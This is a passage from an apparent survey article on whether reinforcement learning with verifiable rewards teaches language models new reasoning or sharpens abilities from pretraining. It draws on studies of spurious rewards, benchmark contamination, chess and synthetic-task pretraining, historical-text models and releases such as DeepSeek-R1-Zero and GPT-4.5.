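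Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the network and only the style had to change, for instance toward longer answers. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting that RLVR changed the model's output probabilities but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, also removed the information from the rewards. Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from 49.4% by 29.1 points. Rewarding answers that matched a known wrong answer raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding attempts by coin toss by 21.4. Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly gained nothing from such rewards or got worse.

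Wrong answers can still be useful in training because many are close to the right one, with mostly sound reasoning behind them, and because a model has to state a readable answer to earn any reward. Gains from coin-toss rewards are harder to explain, since the updates should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute these gains to GRPO's clipping rule, which typically stops reinforcing a token once its probability has grown by 20% in one round. A token that starts at 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, but one that starts at 90% can never reach it. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model is already likely to write. When they disabled clipping, random rewards no longer brought reliable gains, although individual runs improved or worsened by chance.

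Even before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and made up the output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in words alone. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Without any training, starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen's score by 15 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. With correct rewards, the use of code rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words, so these rewards did more than strengthen the habit of writing code.

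Code is only part of the explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that random and similar rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, where it almost never wrote code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score was also unusually easy to raise. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by members of the same team, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method should at least beat ordinary few-shot prompting, which requires no training, before anyone claims it improves reasoning.

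### Test problems in the pretraining data

The other main explanation is that Qwen had seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. Llama-3.1-8B's rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen's rates fell to 0% and 2%. It completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems but none from AIME 2025.

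Shao and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. Random rewards raised the score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, but on AIME 2025 the gains from all rewards other than correct ones ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) objects that Qwen's listed sources do not include a commonly used set of training problems. But the scores are still unreliable if the model has memorised the test.

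Wu, Zhang and colleagues randomly generated long arithmetic expressions to avoid leaked problems. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these expressions, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined its accuracy. They concluded that contamination, not Qwen's strength in mathematics, explained the gains from random rewards. But unlike MATH-500, the new test consisted entirely of calculation, so changes in style or strategy could help less.

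Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, did find gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from early in mid-training. In each of 16 runs, both checkpoints learned from the same stored answers and the same coin-toss rewards. When the earlier checkpoint had written the answers, it improved by 0.6 points on average and the later one by 4.5. The later checkpoint's best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%. But picking the best run requires knowing the right answers, so the averages are a fairer measure of what random rewards can do.

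In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best run's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The training contained no mathematics, so the mathematics the best run used must have come from the starting model.

Contamination therefore explains much of Qwen's improvement on old benchmarks, but not every gain from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) leaves the cause open and adds a third possible explanation, the strength of the starting model. On that view, the clipping effect is too small to matter.

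### Verifying and backtracking

Habits other than writing code also affect how well a model responds to reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B in the same way on the number game Countdown. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy, while Llama stalled at about 30%. Qwen did better because, even before training, it tended to verify its results and backtrack from failed attempts, which Llama rarely did.

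Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that showed these habits. After this priming, reinforcement learning improved Llama about as much as it had improved Qwen. Priming worked about equally well when the example solutions ended in wrong answers, so Llama must have benefited from the habits, not the answers. Further pretraining on mathematical text selected for the same habits also closed the gap with Qwen.

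This fits the view that reinforcement learning strengthens habits that are already present. It also shows that two base models of the same size can differ greatly in how much they have of these habits, and that text can supply the missing ones. Llama presumably already had the arithmetic skills for Countdown, but it needed examples of how to organise a search before rewards could make that search more common.

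### How far the argument reaches

The argument that training draws out existing ability is strong for school and competition mathematics when the starting model is well prepared. Training on a single problem, changing a few hundred bytes of parameters or using a better prompt can each recover much of the gain from full training on tests like MATH-500, and none of these could have taught a model algebra. Scores on harder or newer problems rose less, and correct rewards and larger updates had a clearer advantage on those problems.

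A small amount of training is less informative about whether a model could already combine its skills, because modest gains at each step multiply over a long solution. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* by training models for 100 steps on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then posing problems with two to five operations. Success closely followed the product of the success rates for the individual operations. They call the result a new capability because they count a problem as unsolvable if the model fails it 128 times. With a higher limit, the same result could count as sharpening.

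The experiments also don't establish that pretraining on ordinary human text produced the latent ability. Like Olmo 3, many of today's base models were trained on worked solutions and chains of thought during mid-training. Shao and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data included many solutions with code. If reasoning models wrote some of this text, reinforcement learning on an earlier model contributed to what a later "base" model can do. A small update can show that an ability was present when the update began, but not which earlier stage of training produced it.

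None of these studies tested models on research. Morris and colleagues limit their findings to mathematics problems, and Shao and colleagues limit theirs to the amounts of computation that open-source projects use, which are far below those of frontier laboratories. A prepared model can often reach the known solution to a MATH-500 problem within a few attempts, but an open problem may require a long series of choices that no example in the training text demonstrates. Extending the argument to research would require giving a frontier base model a similarly tiny update and finding that it solved open problems about as often as the fully trained model.

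## Experiments with controlled pretraining data

Outsiders can't easily trace the origin of a latent ability when they don't know everything in a base model's pretraining data. Some researchers avoid this problem by pretraining their own models on data they choose. These models are small and most of the tasks are artificial, but the researchers know what each model was trained on before reinforcement learning, and they can change that data and rerun the experiment.

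### Chess from pretraining to puzzles

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, moved the usual stages of language-model training to chess, where records of human games are plentiful and a program can check every move. They wrote each move as four tokens (the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches and a flag for events such as castling or check), so the whole vocabulary has only 81 tokens. Training went as follows:

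1. In pretraining, a model learned to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. The full collection held 54 billion tokens of fast games from 2022, by players ranging from beginners to masters.
2. The model then imitated synthetic reasoning traces for 33,000 puzzles. To make a trace, an already pretrained chess model proposed several ways the game might continue, and a program wrote them out branch by branch, followed by the correct solution.
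3. Finally, GRPO trained the model on 62,300 puzzles. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if every move of the solution was right and 0 otherwise.

Shen and colleagues removed from the pretraining data every game that passed through a puzzle position, so the models could not have memorised the answers in pretraining. The reasoning traces contained only moves, which were a chess model's guesses. So apart from the solutions, the second stage taught the models no new facts about chess, only how to write out a search.

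The study covers ten sizes of model, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. Four sizes between 20 million and 680 million went on to reinforcement learning, each from 8 to 11 different points in its pretraining, which gave 36 combinations. The results fit this formula:

score = f(loss) + g(N, T) × log10(C / C_ref)

The score is accuracy with one attempt, and the loss is the pretraining loss on held-out human games. C is the computation used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a reference amount of 10^20 operations. The term f(loss) is the score a model reaches when C = C_ref, and g is the number of points added by each tenfold increase in C. The value of g depends on the number of parameters N and the number of pretraining tokens T.

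The loss predicted the score after reinforcement learning very well. Shen and colleagues ranked the models by loss and by score, and the correlation between the rankings was 0.93 after a little reinforcement learning (10^16 operations) and 0.99 after a lot (10^20). The loss predicted scores before reinforcement learning less well. The slope g grew with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84), and model size had a weaker effect. Longer pretraining thus led to a higher score for the same amount of reinforcement learning, and to faster gains from additional reinforcement learning. The gains may be faster because a better-prepared model solves more of the puzzles at least occasionally, so it gets a training signal from more of them.

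The formula describes only the middle of the learning curve. Scores have a maximum, and on easy puzzles the strongest models gained less as they approached it. Shen and colleagues therefore fitted the formula on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. The close link between loss and score may also depend on the experiment's design. Chen, Huang and colleagues showed that two models with equal loss can differ enormously in coverage, but the chess models all learned from the same kind of games by the same recipe, which makes such differences less likely. Their loss also measured how well they predicted chess moves, which is what the puzzles test. The average loss on web text, which some forecasters extrapolate, is much less closely related to research.

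Weak models gained little from reinforcement learning, so when the compute budget was small, it was best to use almost all of it for pretraining. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. According to the fitted formula, the best share also rises for larger models, from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice to 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model does.

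Shen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters. They pretrained it on 200 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text and saved 14 checkpoints. They then gave each checkpoint the same brief training on worked solutions and the same kind of reinforcement learning, on about 25,000 maths problems. Again, a lower loss predicted a higher score after reinforcement learning, and more pretraining tokens predicted faster gains. But because they used only one model size, the loss fell whenever the token count rose, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. About 30% of the pretraining text came from the mid-training mixture for Olmo 3, which includes synthetic reasoning traces, so part of the benefit of longer pretraining may come from training on more of these traces.

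### Likely moves and nearly absent ones

With 16 attempts per puzzle, the chess results looked much more like those of Yue and colleagues. The smallest of the four models improved, but the larger ones barely changed and sometimes got slightly worse. More pretraining improved their 16-attempt scores more than spending the same computation on reinforcement learning did.

Chess let Shen and colleagues see why. For each position, they sampled 128 chains of thought and computed the average probability of every legal move before and after training. If training only sharpened the probabilities in the way that power sampling imitates, the new probabilities would be the old ones raised to a fixed power. Training did sharpen the probabilities on average, but this rule fitted only moderately well, and the best-fitting power varied widely between positions.

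On easy puzzles, the right move was usually already among the starting model's three most likely moves, and training made it more likely. On harder puzzles, training more often raised a right move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often made a wrong top-ranked move more likely while the right move stayed outside the top three. As a result, the model gained some solutions and lost others, so its 16-attempt score hardly changed.

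A starting model can find a move with a probability just under 5% in a modest number of attempts. A chess position typically offers about thirty legal moves, so a player who moved at random would choose each about 3% of the time. A model that gives the right move a 4% probability has a 48% chance of playing it at least once in 16 attempts. Training that makes one such move more likely is still sharpening by most definitions. But if a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, the starting model would solve it only about once in 15,600 attempts. The hard puzzles therefore fit the idea that training assembles solutions from parts that the starting model can already find individually.

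After training, the chains of thought also contained better candidate moves for both sides and more alternatives at each point. However, the models did not look further ahead and still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves.

### Problems just beyond the pretraining range

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled the difficulty of the pretraining data instead of its amount. A program generated networks of quantities that depend on one another and turned each network into a word problem about, for example, the animals in a zoo. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty. Because every intermediate quantity was known, the program could check each step, and a solution counted only if all of its steps were right. This excluded almost all lucky guesses, which complicate the AIME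 results.

They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Then they ran GRPO on 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7 to 10 operations, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20. Given 128 attempts, the pretrained model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost never solved those with 15 to 20.

Reinforcement learning raised the one-attempt score on problems within the pretraining range but never the 128-attempt score, whichever problems it trained on. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond that range, raised the 128-attempt score on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 points. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not produce these gains. Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the productive range the model's "edge of competence". Theory also predicts a useful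 signal in that range.

They argue that this resolves the conflict between the earlier studies. Pretraining text contains a lot of ordinary mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning can only make success more reliable, but few computer-generated puzzles, where there is room for gains. This accounts for much of the difference between Yue and colleagues' results and ProRL's. But the results still depend on k, because a gain at 128 attempts can be a large rise in a success rate that was never zero.

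### How much prior exposure training needs

In another experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested whether reasoning learned in one setting carries over to another. Pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations in a familiar setting, but only the simplest, two-operation problems in a rare one. They varied how often the rare setting appeared in pretraining, then ran reinforcement learning on an equal mixture of the two settings.

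When the rare setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the reasoning to it. At 1%, the trained model could solve problems in the rare setting with as many as 20 operations, though it had seen only two-operation problems there during pretraining. On the hardest problems, many of the correct solutions also had a structure unlike any the researchers had supplied for the familiar setting. So pretraining had to provide the vocabulary and the elementary steps, and reinforcement learning could then build longer solutions from them. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 1% is still about 100 million tokens of very simple problems.

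Mid-training can supply the missing preparation more directly. Zhang, Neubig and Yue compared it with reinforcement learning using equal compute. They counted each reinforcement-learning problem, with its six attempts, as about 20,000 tokens of ordinary training. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations. On the hardest problems, which appeared in neither stage, a combination of mid-training and reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points. Combinations with little reinforcement learning had the best one-attempt scores on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while those with a lot did best on problems with 15 to 20.

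Mid-training shows the model complete correct solutions, so the 10.8 points may reflect that extra information as well as a better order of training. Reinforcement learning can also give the model more information if the reward covers the reasoning. When the researchers rewarded correct steps as well as correct answers, the one-attempt score on the hardest problems rose by another 4 to 5 points.

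### From single functions to chains

These arithmetic models had seen chains of up to ten operations before reinforcement learning. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to chain skills it had learned only one at a time. Each skill was predicting what a particular function, such as one that reverses or repeats a string, does to an input. According to an explainer with the same title (2025), the functions had meaningless names such as func_16, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each one from its definition by rejection fine-tuning, which means imitating its own correct attempts. The researchers then hid the definitions and gave the model problems that applied either a single function or one function to the result of another.

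Reinforcement learning on single functions improved the model's accuracy on those functions but did not teach it to combine them. Once the training included chains of two functions, accuracy rose from near zero to about 30% on unseen chains of three and to about 15% on chains of four. Rejection fine-tuning on chains of two did not produce this improvement. The ability to combine functions also carried over to the number game Countdown, provided the model had separately learned the basic skills the game requires.

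Yuan and colleagues use these results to answer the argument from pass@k. On single functions and, to a lesser extent, on pairs, the starting model caught up when given many attempts, as it had in Yue and colleagues' tests. On chains of three or more, the trained model kept a large lead. They conclude that the curves cross mainly on tasks the starting model could already do.

Training on single functions alone did not raise the model's low starting score on chains, so errors on single functions were not the only cause. The model apparently did not reliably work out the inner function, write down the result and pass it to the outer one. This procedure is general enough to use in another game, which makes the experiment some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can add a way of organising skills. Still, Llama's pretraining text must have contained many nested functions and multi-step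 calculations, so the experiment controlled the model's knowledge of these functions but not its knowledge of how to combine functions in general.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, pretrained a model from scratch on chains of symbol-rewriting steps, so they knew the whole pretraining distribution and could check every step the model wrote. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only final answers, the model solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. With rejection fine-tuning, the model improved quickly at first and then levelled off, much as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

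### When skills do not combine

Other experiments show that models do not automatically combine skills they have learned separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on separate maths skills often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed on problems that needed two together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on the individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

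*Select and Improve* (2026) reports results that conflict more directly with Yuan and colleagues'. Its problems chain several calculations in a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements), each using the result of the one before. When the model had first imitated worked two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. When it had learned only the separate calculations, reinforcement learning brought no improvement. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* also attributes the ability to imitation. It used an invented programming language with 119 basic operations, in which the base model started at zero, and found that training on examples established the ability to combine operations.

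The difference may come from the problems used for reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues included two-part problems, which their model could presumably solve occasionally. *Select and Improve* started with chains of three to five parts. A model that has never seen a chain may fail at these every time and learn nothing. If so, either worked two-part examples or easy two-part problems can give a model its first successes.

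That doesn't explain the February 2026 experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues, in which models trained only on single operations improved on chains of two to five. The operations came from four artificial systems, including a number line that uses letters for digits and counts in base seven, and the rotations of a Rubik's cube. After training on 12,800 single operations, the models reliably solved 22.6% of the test problems that they had failed in all 128 attempts beforehand. A problem counted as reliably solved if at least 12.5% of attempts succeeded, and the average success rate on the reliably solved problems was 60%.

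Evaluating a longer expression in these systems follows the same left-to-right routine as ordinary arithmetic, which instruction-trained models can already follow. They probably lacked only accuracy, whereas Yuan and colleagues' model also had to learn the routine. Success on whole problems closely matched the product of success on their steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96, which supports this interpretation. Training also reduced Llama and Gemma models' accuracy on some single operations that they had previously mastered, but this mostly did not happen with Qwen models.

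### Sudden learning on unfamiliar puzzles

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for a task that no pretraining text could have covered. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In their version, the model writes the factory as a program in an invented syntax. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept every tape containing a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles. These 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 1 in 4,300 at 95% confidence.

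The model learned nothing from ordinary GRPO because no attempt earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. The model improved at first but soon stopped, and it still wrote almost no fully correct programs. When they used this partial credit only as a warm-up and then went back to rewarding only fully correct programs, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly climbed to almost 100%. Researchers call such a jump after a long apparent standstill "grokking".

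The model still produced some correct programs during the standstill. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each, so even a 0.5% success rate would have yielded about four correct programs per step, or some 1,700 over the whole period. The warm-up was decisive because it brought the model to the point where such successes occurred. It also provided information about how close a program was to correct, such as whether it passed eight tests out of ten or only two, which a final check does not. This agrees with the theoretical result that feedback on parts of an answer can make an otherwise unlearnable problem learnable.

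Sun and colleagues used programs that simulate a bouncing ball to test how far such learning carries over. Models trained separately on a rotating container and a rotating object made solid progress on scenes where both rotate, but they kept failing on scenes that call for a different approach, such as those with special starting conditions that make the ball repeat the same path forever. Every model they tried, including GPT-5, which was then the strongest, also failed on some Manufactoria families. Reinforcement learning could produce a procedure that the starting model almost never wrote, given graded feedback and many similar puzzles to practise on. Open research problems usually come with neither, and those that need a new approach resemble the cases on which the training failed.

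### The relativity test

In synthetic experiments, the researcher decides which skills a solution requires. Nobody has a list of the skills that research requires, but researchers can train a model only on text from before a certain date and test it on later discoveries. The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported in February 2026 that Hassabis would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity independently, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said that success would amount to artificial general intelligence. An earlier version, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, also asked whether a system could invent the game of Go instead of just playing it well. Hassabis found that AI systems lacked the ability to form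 new hypotheses, as opposed to proving existing ones.

The test could help distinguish between the explanations of research ability. If a base model proposed general relativity within a feasible number of attempts, the ability would have been latent in the text of the period. If only a model with reinforcement learning managed it, the reinforcement learning would have assembled or added something. The result would also depend heavily on the cutoff. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, so a model trained on text up to that year would start with important parts of the answer. A model trained only on text up to 1900 would have to find those as well.

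Michael Hla's *Machina Mirabilis* (April 2026) is an attempt of this harder kind. Hla trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. Before reinforcement learning, its answers leaned toward classical ideas. Power sampling failed on this model, which is unsurprising because a discovery that overturns accepted theory is almost never a model's most probable answer. Reinforcement learning produced glimpses of later physics, but Hla distrusts them.

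### Programming with text from before 1931

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie, a larger model of this kind with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

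Since digital computers did not exist in 1930, programming is a good test of what a model can do beyond its training text. Levine and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of Python problems written to test Codex. They put a few random Python functions in the prompt as examples and gave each model 100 attempts per problem. Models trained on old text did far worse than their counterparts trained on modern text, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Their correct solutions were all either one simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt.

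In their most interesting example, the prompt contained a cipher function that shifts each letter forward by five places, and talkie wrote the function that reverses it by changing one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows some understanding of inverse functions. The evidence is modest, because a model that copies the given function with a random small change might produce the right one within 100 attempts. Even so, the programming result is a cleaner test of generalisation than most, since everything the model could learn about Python was in the prompt. It shows that a model can gain a little programming ability from text that contains no programs, but that such text accounts for almost none of the modern twin's ability.

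### Modern judges, leaks and scale

Neither project gives clear evidence about discovery, because both used modern AI models as judges in their later training, and a judge trained on modern physics can pass some of it on. Even 10,000 simple right-or-wrong marks can carry up to 10,000 bits, about as much as 200 words of plain text, which would be enough to state the main ideas of a theory. The real amount is surely smaller, but a judge that rewards any answer resembling the modern one can still lead a model to the right words without the reasoning behind them.

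Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge how well talkie followed instructions, not how well it did physics, and then trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour in anachronistic ways, and an earlier version wrote in bullet-point lists after the training. The programming tests depend much less on this training, because the models learned from the examples in the prompt. The researchers hope that models trained on old text can eventually be used as judges. For the relativity test, that would create the opposite problem, since a judge limited to the views of 1911 might well mark general relativity as wrong. It would be safer to base the reward on observations. For example, astronomers had already measured an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, and a program could check whether a proposed theory predicts it.

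Text catalogued as old can also contain later knowledge, for example when a library records the wrong date or a modern editor adds an introduction. Despite a filter for anachronisms, talkie can state some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such a leak hardly affects a programming test, but a single paragraph about curved space would spoil the relativity test.

The small size of these models is the greater obstacle to interpreting a failure. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training talkie took almost 50 times as much computation as training Hla's model, but only about a fifteenth as much as training GPT-3. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduces another historical model, TypewriterLM, compares how well such models predict text from before and after their cutoff dates, measured as average surprise in bits per byte.

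| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Text before cutoff | Text after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 2023 | 0.86 | 1.21 |

The comparison is rough because the models' texts differ, and poor scans probably explain part of the gap. Levine and colleagues found that training on conventional machine transcriptions of old books was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Still, the historical models are clearly worse at predicting text from their own period than Llama is at predicting text from its own. In the chess study, models with a higher loss scored lower after reinforcement learning, and models with less pretraining text improved more slowly. For both reasons, Hla's model would be a poor candidate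 for reinforcement learning, even if the physics of 1900 contained everything a stronger model needed.

The supply of historical text limits how capable a model trained only on it can be. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. No model at that level has solved a major open problem in modern mathematics or physics, even with the whole web to learn from. So if a historical model of that size failed to find relativity, the cause could be its size rather than a lack of latent ability in the text.

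## What the released models of 2024 to 2026 show

Academic groups can rarely afford to experiment on models as large as those that do research. But since 2024, developers have released several large models that differ mainly in how much pretraining or reinforcement learning they had. Comparing their scores provides a natural experiment. Other conditions also varied, but the differences in training are far larger than in any of the controlled studies.

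### DeepSeek-R1-Zero before and after

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the clearest case because its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model and published scores from before and after. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They ran GRPO for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and the required format, and this stage of training included no worked solutions.

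On AIME 2024, the share of correct attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Majority voting raised the trained model's score to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's. In the token-borrowing experiments, GRPO had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on AIME problems by only about 9 points.

The starting score of 15.6% is compatible with very different amounts of latent ability. If the base model solved each problem in 15.6% of attempts, 16 attempts per problem would solve 93% of them. If it always solved the same five of the 30 problems and no others, more attempts would add nothing. The true distribution is somewhere between these cases, and the two averages do not show where.

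An intermediate model is better evidence of what a lighter intervention could do. To make the final R1 model's reasoning more readable, Guo and colleagues first trained V3-Base to imitate a few thousand conversational chains of thought. This version scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, so imitation alone produced about 70% of R1-Zero's gain. Like other worked solutions, these examples may have taught the model new methods, but a few thousand examples are very little compared with 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining.

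Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and they trace some of this potential to the pretraining text. The text came from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added on purpose, but it included a lot of mathematics and code, and some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3-Base had therefore been trained on a large amount of written reasoning, some of it from other language models.

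### Longer answers and the "aha moment"

R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout training, until its chains of thought ran to hundreds or thousands of tokens. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. In one solution, an intermediate version stopped partway, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment", and started again. Guo and colleagues say the model developed these habits by itself, since they had rewarded only its answers and their format.

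Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested whether the habits were new. They ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH questions with DeepSeek's prompt and found that it already wrote "Aha", "wait" and suggestions to verify the problem. R1-Zero did this more often, but its responses that included such reflection were not necessarily more accurate than the others. This fits the experiments in which inserting "Wait" by rule made answers worse. These words are therefore a poor measure of what training improved.

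Liu and colleagues also found a reason why longer answers need not mean better reasoning. GRPO, as DeepSeek first published it, divides each answer's update by the answer's length. With an advantage of −1, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a penalty of 0.001 per token, while one of 10,000 tokens gets 0.0001. Among wrong answers, training therefore favours the long ones. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and a second one, which distorts how much easy and hard questions count, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and accuracy did not fall. But the formula that Guo and colleagues give for R1-Zero contains no division by length, so the bias may not have affected that run.

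At least some of the extra length in R1-Zero's responses was useful. At training step 8,200, its developers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The old limit had presumably been cutting off attempts that would have succeeded.

R1-Zero also needed a base model that sometimes succeeded. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports the same requirement for a range of open models. Liu and colleagues found that V3-Base, like every other base model they tested, solved some problems when given eight attempts at each.

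### GPT-4.5 and the smaller reasoning models

R1-Zero shows what reinforcement learning did to one base model. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, helps show what more pretraining could have done instead. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) describes it as the company's largest model and an example of scaling up pretraining. It had the usual instruction training, including reinforcement learning from human ratings, but it does not write a long chain of thought before answering.

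OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-4.5. Fortune (2025) reported outside estimates of 4 to 5 trillion parameters, compared with up to 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. Prices are another rough indication of size. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) lists $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, $15 for the reasoning model o1 and $2.50 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous general model.

The table combines figures from OpenAI and from Guo and colleagues. The final R1 and o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, both came out in January 2025.

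| Model | Trained to reason at length | AIME 2024 | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 9.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36.7% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 87.3% | 79.7% |

GPT-4.5 scored 27 points higher than GPT-4o in mathematics and 18 points higher in science. This closed about a third of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini in mathematics and two thirds in science. Fortune reported that many early users also found GPT-4.5 weaker than o1, o3-mini and R1 in mathematics, coding and logic.

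The comparison separates the effects of pretraining and reasoning training because GPT-4.5 had more pretraining and no reasoning training, while o3-mini had reasoning training and, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, a much smaller network. o3-mini did better at mathematics, which suggests that a low pretraining loss is not enough to make mathematical ability available on request. But pretraining brought other benefits. GPT-4.5 scored 32.6% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, against 10.8% for o3-mini, and it also did better on a multilingual knowledge test. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, o3-mini led by 61.0% to 38.0%.

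Several things besides reinforcement learning could have contributed to the reasoning models' lead. The most important is the extra computation in their longer answers. The training data differed too, and OpenAI has disclosed little about it. Distillation also complicates the comparison, because a small reasoning model may have learned from a larger one's solutions, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 partly on data derived from smaller models.

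However, answer length is only partly a separate factor, because writing a long and useful chain of thought is part of what reinforcement learning teaches. An experiment that held length equal would therefore leave out some of what the trained model had learned.

The comparison also lacks a fourth model, one with GPT-4.5's pretraining and o3-mini's reinforcement learning, so nobody can tell how much the extra pretraining would have helped after reasoning training. The chess experiments suggest it would have helped a lot, since models with more pretraining gained faster from reinforcement learning. OpenAI also predicted that models like GPT-4.5 would be a stronger foundation for reasoning. However, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's next major release, GPT-5, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company had concentrated on further training of a smaller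 model.

### The reasoning step in units of pretraining

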